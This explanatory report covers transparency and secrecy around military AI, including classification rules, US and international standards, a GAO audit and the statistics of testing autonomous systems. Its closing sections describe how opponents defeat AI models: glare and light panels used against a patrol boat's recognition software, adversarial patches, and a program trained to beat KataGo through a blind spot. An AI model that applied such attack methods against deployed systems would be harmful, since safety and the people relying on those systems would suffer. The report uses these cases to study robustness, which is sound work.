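# Transparency about the behaviour of military AI systems and secrecy about their vulnerabilities

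## What does transparency about a military AI system mean, and to whom?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, pick out targets, plan strikes and steer uncrewed vehicles. Governments that field these systems promise that they will behave predictably and within the law. Outsiders can rarely check this promise because most of the evidence for it is secret. Governments keep it secret because a thorough record of how a system performs also shows where it fails, and an enemy could use that information. This makes it difficult to meet calls for "transparency" about military AI. The word is also ambiguous, since it covers several kinds of information and several kinds of reader.

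### The systems, and what autonomy adds

Many of the systems are software on a screen. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, during the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

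Commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots, now run inside Maven and other classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) recounts a public quarrel over their terms of use. The AI company Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and moved its work to other companies' models. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes another tool, which relies on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

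Other systems are built into drones and ships. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it; some now carry software that recognises objects in camera images. In September 2026, the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel called Seahawk to the Middle East with an aircraft carrier's escort group, the first deployment of its kind according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reported orders for 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) lists predicting when equipment will need repair, managing stocks and sorting the wounded for treatment among other military uses of AI. The sharpest disputes over disclosure concern software that helps to choose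 targets or to use force.

A system is autonomous to the extent that it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Target-recognition software that draws a box around a truck and leaves the next move to an analyst is less autonomous than a loitering munition that strikes whatever matches its target profile. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why the difference matters in a crisis. A human crew can work with an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense in the situation, so its commander has to settle its actions in advance. Language models have since become far better at following loosely worded instructions, but somebody must still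 decide beforehand how much latitude the machine has. With no crew aboard, there may also be nobody on the spot to notice that the order has stopped making sense.

Written rules therefore matter a great deal when a system is autonomous. A *behaviour standard* is a stated rule about what a system may or must do in given conditions, such as not firing unless fired upon.

### Four kinds of information

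Diplomats, soldiers and engineers use "transparency" in different senses. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, found that some governments mean disclosing something about how they test their systems. Others mean that their own commanders should understand a system well enough to step in when it errs. Marijan uses "internal transparency" for what a military's own people can know and "external transparency" for openness towards allies and others outside. Engineers use the term for whether anyone can follow how a model reached its output.

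People who mean different things by "transparency" can misunderstand each other. The 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, calls for methods and documentation that are transparent to "relevant defense personnel". A state could fully comply with that provision and tell outsiders nothing. In the case of Gaza, journalists' reports on Israel's target-generation software raised questions about how it functioned and performed. Israel replied with a rule about its use of AI, saying that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement, and gave little information about how the software worked.

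An invented case helps separate the kinds of information. Suppose a navy buys an autonomous patrol boat to guard an anchorage beside a fishing ground. The boat carries cameras, a radar and a gun. It may warn and shadow other vessels, but it may not fire unless fired upon. In trials, the engineers discover that when the sun is low, glare washes out the camera image and the recognition software labels some fishing vessels as armed fast craft. The boat warns a mislabelled trawler and approaches it closely. If the software then mistakes a distress flare for a muzzle flash, the boat fires on the trawler.

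The navy could disclose four things about this boat:

- **The rules.** The boat does not fire unless fired upon.
- **The test process.** This covers how long the trials lasted, in what weather and who ran them. It matters whether the navy did any *operational testing*, meaning tests with ordinary crews in realistic combat conditions, or relied on the developer's own trials.
- **The test results.** These are the error rates, overall and for each condition.
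- **The known vulnerabilities.** A *vulnerability* is a flaw or limit that makes a system fail or that an enemy can exploit. Here it is the glare, with the sun angles at which it does its damage.

Process and results together make up most of what engineers call *assurance*, the evidence that a system will behave as specified. (Engineers also call part of this work verification. In arms control, *verification* means one party checking that another keeps to a rule, and the word has only that sense here.)

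How finely the navy breaks down its results makes a large difference. Suppose the software misread 25 of 10,000 encounters with other vessels during trials, or one in 400. Only 400 of the encounters took place in low sun, but they accounted for 20 of the errors. The error rate was therefore one in 20 in glare and about one in 1,900 in all other light. Publishing only the overall rate would not help an enemy much, but it would be of little use to anyone else. If the navy moved the boat to a station where half of all encounters happened in low sun at dawn or dusk, the expected error rate would rise to about one in 40, ten times the published figure. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* when the conditions of use differ from those in which a model was trained or tested. Publishing the breakdown by light would warn a careful reader of this problem, but it would also reveal the vulnerability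 to an enemy.

### Five audiences

The boat's operator has the most urgent need to know about the vulnerability, in practical terms. Marijan cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, who argues that a commander need not be able to explain how a system functions as long as he knows when it will and will not work correctly. The patrol boat's operator needs one instruction, which is to take over at dawn and dusk.

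The state's own overseers instead have to decide whether to buy more boats and where to allow them. They include the legislators who fund the boat, the officials who judge its tests, and the lawyers who conduct a *weapons review*, the legal examination that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to carry out on new weapons. Allies may sail alongside the boat, and rivals may meet it in disputed water. The public pays for the boat, and its mistakes could harm the fishing crews, who are also members of the public.

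| Audience | Rules | Test process | Test results | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Essential | Helps in judging how far to trust the boat | Essential for the hours of the patrol | Essential: when to take control |
| Own overseers | Essential | Essential | Essential, with the breakdown | Essential for setting limits on use |
| Allies | Harmless, useful at close quarters | Mostly harmless | Depends on the ally | Useful in joint patrols, but may leak |
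| Rivals | Can prevent a clash | Harmless in outline | Dangerous in detail | Dangerous: when and where to approach |
| Public | Mostly harmless | Harmless in outline | Average harmless, breakdown reaches rivals | Would protect fishing crews, reaches rivals |

A demand for "transparency" could refer to any of these twenty cells. Telling a rival that the boat never fires first does the navy little harm and may keep a nervous captain from shooting. Telling the same rival about the glare would give him ways to exploit it. He could send attackers in among real fishing vessels at sunrise, when the operators have learned to ignore the boat's alarms, or steer trawlers towards the boat and film what happens. At other times of day, he might get the same effect with panels that throw light into the cameras. Such panels would be an *adversarial input*, an object or signal that an opponent designs to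 make a model err. Marijan similarly warns that too much openness could show malicious actors how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation.

Publishing what is in the rules column still carries some risk. A captain who knows that the boat will not fire first can crowd it. More exact rules also reveal more. For example, "the boat hands control to a person whenever the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon" is a good behaviour standard, but an attentive reader can learn nearly everything about the glare from it.

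Public statements by companies and officials tend to fall towards the left of the table. Leidos, which built Seahawk, says the vessel complies with the international rules for preventing collisions, steers around areas marked as off limits, switches to other communication links when its main one drops out and can follow its route without GPS. These are all rules and abilities. Naval Today does not report how often the collision avoidance fails, or in what sea conditions. The remarks on Maven that Harper collected similarly include a count of targets struck but not of targets misidentified.

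A government also cannot inform its own public about a military AI system without informing its rivals, who can read whatever the public can. China's official military news site, for example, has carried an article on how US forces use Maven to drive their "intelligent transformation" (中国军网, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*).

Rivals have some legitimate claim to information. The government across the water does not want the patrol boat to shoot its fishermen, and neither navy wants a software error to start a war. States use *confidence-building measures*, such as notification or information-sharing, to lower the risk of war by mistake without limiting weapons. CNAS proposes them for military AI. These measures work best with the information on the left of the table, but a worried neighbour would most like to know the information on the right.

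### How classification and compartmentation work

States commonly grade their secrets by the harm that release would do. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set up a uniform system for this. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, designated officials may classify information if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and if it concerns one of the subjects on a list. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* reproduces the list, which includes "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". That wording covers the glare problem, and it would also cover an account of the boat's successes.

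The three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage officials expect from disclosure. Officials usually record their original decisions in a written guide, and staff who later write about the same facts apply the same markings. A citizen who requests the trial report under the Freedom of Information Act will probably not get it, because the act allows agencies to withhold properly classified records.

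To read a classified file, a person must hold a clearance for its level and need the information for his or her work. For the most sensitive programmes, security officers also keep a list of the people allowed access. This practice, called *compartmentation*, limits how much one spy or careless officer can give away. It also means two people with the same clearance who work on the same boat may not be free to discuss it with each other.

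American officials are unhappy with their own classification system. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memorandum in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for wrong classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", or unconnected channels. An official notice in August had mentioned high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The complaint is at least as old as the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which became law in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). Feinberg's remedy is a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, which could eventually hold the authoritative record of every original classification decision. In late November, Federal News Network's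 *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was rolling out a new system.

Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, told Lawrence that information with too low a marking can expose a capability or a plan, while information with too high a marking may never reach the organisations that need it, including coalition partners. He also raised the problem of aggregation, in which an adversary works out a secret by combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own. For example, our navy might publish the dates of its trials, a rule about handing over control at certain hours and a contract for polarising camera filters. An adversary could infer from the three documents together that the system has trouble with glare, even though none of them mentions it.

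Unal and Richard note that militaries design and use AI models with a mixture of open and classified information, which makes public scrutiny harder. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior research official at the Department of Defense, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. An outside researcher who wanted to repeat a military's test of an AI model might lack the data, the model and a lawful place to run the test.

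Under this system, a security officer places the engineers' report on the patrol boat's glare problem in a compartment. The officer who plans the dawn patrols has a clearance but is not on the compartment's access list. She reads in the manual that the boat misreads one vessel in 400, and sends it out among the trawlers at sunrise. Nobody lied to her, and the security officer followed the rules, but the result is *overconfident deployment*. This means fielding a system, or using it more widely, in the belief that it is more reliable than the full evidence supports.

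The navy could instead have sent the report to every ship, every ally and every harbour master on the coast. The planning officer would have known about the glare and the fishing crews would have stayed clear at dawn, but the enemy would soon have known about it too. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*: information that proves a system behaves well, or exposes its faults in time, can also help a rival fight the state that reveals it. Between rival states, the trade-off hinders verification. Within a single force, hiding a weakness from the enemy can also hide it from the people who have to work around it. It is hard to work out which parts of the glare report the navy can share, and how widely, before sharing them helps an attacker more than it protects fishing crews.

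## What do current standards require of these systems, and are they followed?

A navy that wanted to send the patrol boat to sea today could consult many written standards. Nearly all of them list qualities the boat should have, such as reliability, but few give a figure or condition for checking whether it has them.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed policy on weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which applies across the department. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Designers of both must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They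 must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not select new targets.

The directive does not ban any weapon outright, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", as the Washington think tank CSIS noted before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits. An office that wants to build an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials or show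 that the weapon is exempt. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel, provided they fire at equipment and not people. The patrol boat might qualify, depending on whether officials classify an attacking speedboat with a crew aboard as equipment.

Department staff must follow the directive, although the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. The department does not publish the reviews, so outsiders must judge compliance from what a weapon does in the field.

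Even the category a weapon belongs to can be impossible to determine from the ground. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. Anduril says the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same aircraft would be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on whether the operator makes that decision, and a witness on the ground could not tell which. In Libya, UN investigators described a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that engaged retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

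The directive's central phrase is also deliberately loose. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the wording had to be flexible because the right level of human judgment varies with the setting. This is reasonable, because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for an officer to approve each interception. But it also means that almost any arrangement can count as "appropriate" if the department thinks so. Just Security found a similar gap in the term "specific target group". If an officer sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may attack them one by one.

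In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the rules on national security AI will be secret. The Council on Foreign Relations observed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

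### The same principles, many signatures

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, whether or not it is used in weapons: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that each system has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and documentation. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

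In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles whose definition of reliability closely follows the American one and adds a reference to NATO or national certification. Under the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, systems should also have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. Its endorsers promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out, and each decides what is appropriate. Neither text is legally binding.

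The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) involved more states and produced voluntary documents. Governments endorsed a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. The Blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement, safeguards against malfunction, and personnel who can understand and trace a system's outputs. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

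Britain has gone further in turning its principles into duties for named people. The Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, published in 2024 as JSP 936, bind its own staff. Each of the ministry's component organisations has since nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By then, an advisory panel with members from universities, industry and civil society had met ten times and reviewed real cases. Outsiders can therefore check that the posts and the panel exist, but their existence does not show how any particular system behaves.

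IEEE, the engineers' professional body, completed its standard 7001 for all kinds of autonomous systems in 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For a user, level 1 is roughly a manual that explains how the system works and what it does in sample situations. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a situation the user describes. An inspector with access to the patrol boat could establish its level in an afternoon. But the standard grades only explanations, so a boat that mistook a trawler for a warship would still score well if it explained clearly why.

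| Text | What it asks for | Does it bind? | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over force, realistic testing, senior review of some weapons | Yes, within the department, with waivers | Rarely, as reviews are unpublished |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Five qualities, including reliable and traceable | As department policy, without thresholds | No |
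| NATO principles, 2021 | Six similar qualities | Politically | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Defined uses, testing, a way to switch off | No | Only if a state published nothing at all |
| REAIM documents | Human involvement, safeguards, staff who understand the system | No | No |
| British JSP 936 | Named officers and internal checks | Yes, within the ministry | Missing posts, yes; bad behaviour, no |
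| IEEE 7001 | A graded level of explanation for each audience | Only where a buyer or regulator adopts it | Yes, with access to the system |

### Turning "reliable" into a rule for the patrol boat

A principle names a quality, such as reliability. A testable rule must also state the conditions, the measurement and the limit, so that two people who distrust each other could run the same test and would have to accept the same result. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is a sound engineering definition, but it cannot be tested until someone specifies what the system must do, what counts as a failure and which conditions apply.

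For the patrol boat, the navy might fill them in like this:

> The software misreads at most one vessel in 500 when the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon and waves are under two metres. This rate is measured over at least 5,000 encounters with ordinary crews at the controls. When the sun is lower, the boat hands control to its operator within five seconds and keeps its gun locked until the operator accepts control.

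We can now judge the trials described earlier against the rule. In ordinary light the boat made 5 errors in 9,600 encounters, well inside the limit, provided that the waves and crews were as the rule specifies. In low sun it made 20 errors in 400, or 25 times the permitted rate, which is why the rule's second sentence bars the software from making the decision. The average of one error in 400 is irrelevant because the rule doesn't use an average. The second sentence needs a separate test, in which the navy would send vessels towards the boat at dawn, time each handover and try to make the gun fire before the operator had accepted. The boat would fail if the gun fired early even once.

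An outsider would still have trouble checking whether this rule was followed. To check the error rate, they would need the navy's log of every encounter, because a fishing village hears about the trawler that the boat harassed but not about the hundreds it correctly ignored. To check the handover, they would need to know who was in control, and a boat under remote command looks the same from a nearby vessel as one steering itself. "Does not fire unless fired upon" is easier to check, since a single unprovoked shot breaks it, but after an incident both sides would still argue over whether the flash the boat detected was a flare or a gun.

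Many official tools fall between a principle and a rule. DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a toolkit for project teams, is a list of questions. One asks whether the contract secures access for auditing the model, and another asks whether the team and its supplier have budgeted for continuous monitoring. A manager can answer these yes or no, which makes them more definite than a principle such as "traceable". However, the questions concern contracts and budgets, so a team could answer yes to all of them and still field software that fails in some conditions, such as at sunrise.

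### The January 2026 strategy

"Responsible AI" was the Pentagon's name for putting the 2020 principles into practice. A 2021 memorandum set out six priorities, or "tenets", for this work: governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, how the department develops and buys it, the checking of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and staff. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of work. According to the plan, responsibility would speed up adoption, because troops would use tools they had reason to trust.

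In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the strategy's effect on the older policy. Under the strategy, Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it and required the chief digital and AI office to bring existing AI policy into line.

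The new condition concerns what a supplier may forbid its customer to do, so it gives the term a different subject from the 2020 principles, which concern how a system behaves and who can audit it. A model with no restrictions could still confuse ambulances with troop carriers. The department can argue that the two subjects are linked, because a commander cannot depend on software that a company might restrict in the middle of a war. For that reason, the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops rely on. But a system can fail its users in other ways, and the strategy's new condition does not address them.

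In October, GAO still described Responsible AI as the means of implementing the older principles. But Hegseth argued in a January speech at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### What the auditors found

GAO's audit is the best public evidence on whether the department follows its own principles. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and that the true number was probably higher. The auditors surveyed ten components of the department about one use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the special operations and cyber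 commands. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Four of the ten respondents reported that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven of the ten expected someone to monitor their system's outputs continuously once it was in use, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six offices had identified risks in operating their system and four had not, but the six are not necessarily doing worse, because a team that looks hard for risks will usually find some.

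Results were better for the tenet on governance. Every component had taken at least one step towards it, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and are, she said, "not a department instruction", so an office that ignored them had not, strictly speaking, broken a rule.

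Two complaints from the survey concern secrecy. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where the checklists would presumably matter most. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Commercial secrecy can therefore leave a military without information about its own system even before the military classifies anything.

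The department's council for coordinating Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest during its restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

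Ten cases cannot show how common any of this is, as GAO cautioned. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 45 to 280 of the 378 reported uses. The uncertainty is greater than that because GAO instead took one case from each organisation, regardless of how many it runs. The answers are also self-reported, and "don't know" may mean that another office has a plan.

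The survey shows that some offices were building AI for the US military without turning its stated principles into requirements. EconoTimes gives the survey period as 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely within the long break in meetings of the council meant to help those offices. Because the survey took place five months before the new strategy, its figures cannot show whether the push for speed has made compliance better or worse. They also don't measure how the systems behave, since a target recogniser might work very well without any requirements drawn from the tenets, or poorly with a full set.

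### Geneva, November 2026

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, hold the only talks that include the major military powers and could produce a worldwide rule on lethal autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, they gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons but put off deciding whether it will be binding, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

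Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted much more. Like a majority of the participating governments, they believed that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

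The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night of bargaining over the proposed treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

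Opinions on the result differ. The Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. This would avoid the veto, but the states that build most of these weapons could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

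The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* is still a draft, and it states that no part has consensus until every part does. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and it proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. That phrase closely resembles the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds "control".

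Wording on predictability has been added and removed during drafting. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to restore language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations" for testing and evaluating weapons. By July the draft required all four properties. A separate paragraph prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross singled out both provisions in its August comments (ICRC, 2026). In September the experts adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down, so the July wording shows what the drafters considered but not what states have accepted.

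Even the July version would have been hard to enforce. Its four requirements, like the American principles, set no threshold or test. The prohibition is firmer, but it depends on what a state could anticipate before it attacked, and the evidence for that comes from the state's own trials. A government accused of breaking it could reply that secret trials had shown the weapon's effects to be predictable.

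## Why is it hard to show how an autonomous system will behave?

Even if such a government handed over everything, including its secret trials, an inspector would still struggle to say how the patrol boat will behave next year in a crowded strait. She could have the boat, its source code, its trained recognition model, all the logs and as much time at sea as she likes. The remaining obstacles are technical, and the navy's own test team faces them too.

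### Counting failures that almost never happen

The navy might claim that the boat wrongly opens fire in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Fifty boats that each meet 20 vessels a day have 1,000 encounters a day, so with an error rate of one in 10,000, the fleet would still shoot at somebody by mistake about every ten days.

The inspector runs trials, and the boat makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. She wants the highest rate that her clean record still leaves plausible. By convention, she takes the rate at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time, so she solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

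> p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that an autonomous boat's failure rate is below one in 100. To support a navy's claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, she needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If the boat fails once, she needs about 47,000 trials in total, and if it fails twice, about 63,000. If each trial is a staged encounter lasting ten minutes, 30,000 trials take 208 days of testing around the clock.

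The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 30,000 images of one trawler in under 17 minutes, but they provide little more evidence than a single trial. A month of encounters with the same four hired fishing boats has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Even 30,000 clean trials cover only one software version in one set of conditions. The inspector might distinguish three kinds of light, three sea states, three levels of visibility and four types of vessel, or 108 combinations. Supporting the claim separately for each combination would take 3.24 million clean trials, or about 62 years of staged encounters.

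A statistician would tell her not to bother filling every combination. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in the separate conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

> overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Low sun had a weight of only 4% in the navy's trials, so the average error rate could be one in 400 even with a rate of one in 20 in low sun. If the inspector draws 30,000 encounters at random from the mix that the boat will meet, her bound holds for that mix, however many conditions it contains. But it holds only for that mix, which she has to know in advance.

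Simulation can take over part of the work. A large computer can run millions of encounters in the time a crew needs for a few hundred. Simulation suits testing code with well-defined inputs, such as the logic that hands control to the operator, and it can include scenes too dangerous to stage with real fishermen. It can also search for bad cases, which the inspector then reproduces at sea. But a failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the real system only to the extent that the simulator matches conditions at sea. If the programmers left out the way low sun glints off wet decks, three million clean runs provide no evidence about glare. The inspector has to run the same scenes in both settings and compare the results to find out how far to trust the simulator, which still requires sea trials, though fewer. The differences can be hard to predict. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical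 Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the layout of printed patterns that worked best against a detector on the computer was not the one that worked best outdoors.

### Conditions that the trials left out

Distribution shift can make the weighted average wrong in two ways. Sometimes only the weights change, as when the boat moves to a station with more low sun, and anyone who has the results broken down by light can recalculate the overall rate. It is worse when the boat meets a condition that never appeared in the trials, because there is no p for that condition to put into the sum.

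Careful testing can itself leave a system unreliable outside the conditions in which it was tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers trained its model on many kinds of landscape but validated it only in temperate Europe. After each round of trials, the engineers adjust the system, which makes it fit European conditions a little better. It may then perform poorly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Differences that a person would think irrelevant can also cause failures. Because engineers can only partly trace how such a model reaches its output, these failures may go unnoticed for some time.

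A system trained to detect people can miss them when they move or look different from the people in its training data. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, published by Task & Purpose, recounts an example that Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told Paul Scharre for a book. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres and two who hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly.

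A model trained on today's far larger image collections would probably recognise a man turning somersaults, but the way the Marines found the gap is still relevant. They had a goal, some imagination and no access to the code, and they tried things that the engineers had not thought to record.

### An opponent who looks for the worst case

An opponent can change the weights in the average by choosing when and how to attack. If he knows about the glare, he can attack only at sunrise, and the error rate that matters is then one in 20, whatever the average is. He can also look for a situation that would arise by chance in only one encounter in a million, and then create it every time. Thirty thousand random trials would probably not include that situation, so even if the system passed them all, they wouldn't show how it would behave there.

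The clearest measurements of this come from the board game Go. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and query that copy's network during its own look-ahead to learn how KataGo would reply.

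The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo looked ahead using 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games, though only 50 were played.

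The attacking program played Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it had learned only to exploit one blind spot. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before its ring of stones was captured, sometimes until the move before. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers knew, anyone exploiting the flaw. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

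KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the patched version, again with a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own patching, which had continued. The second was to train an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program, which the researchers built on a different kind of neural network in case the flaw lay in the old design.

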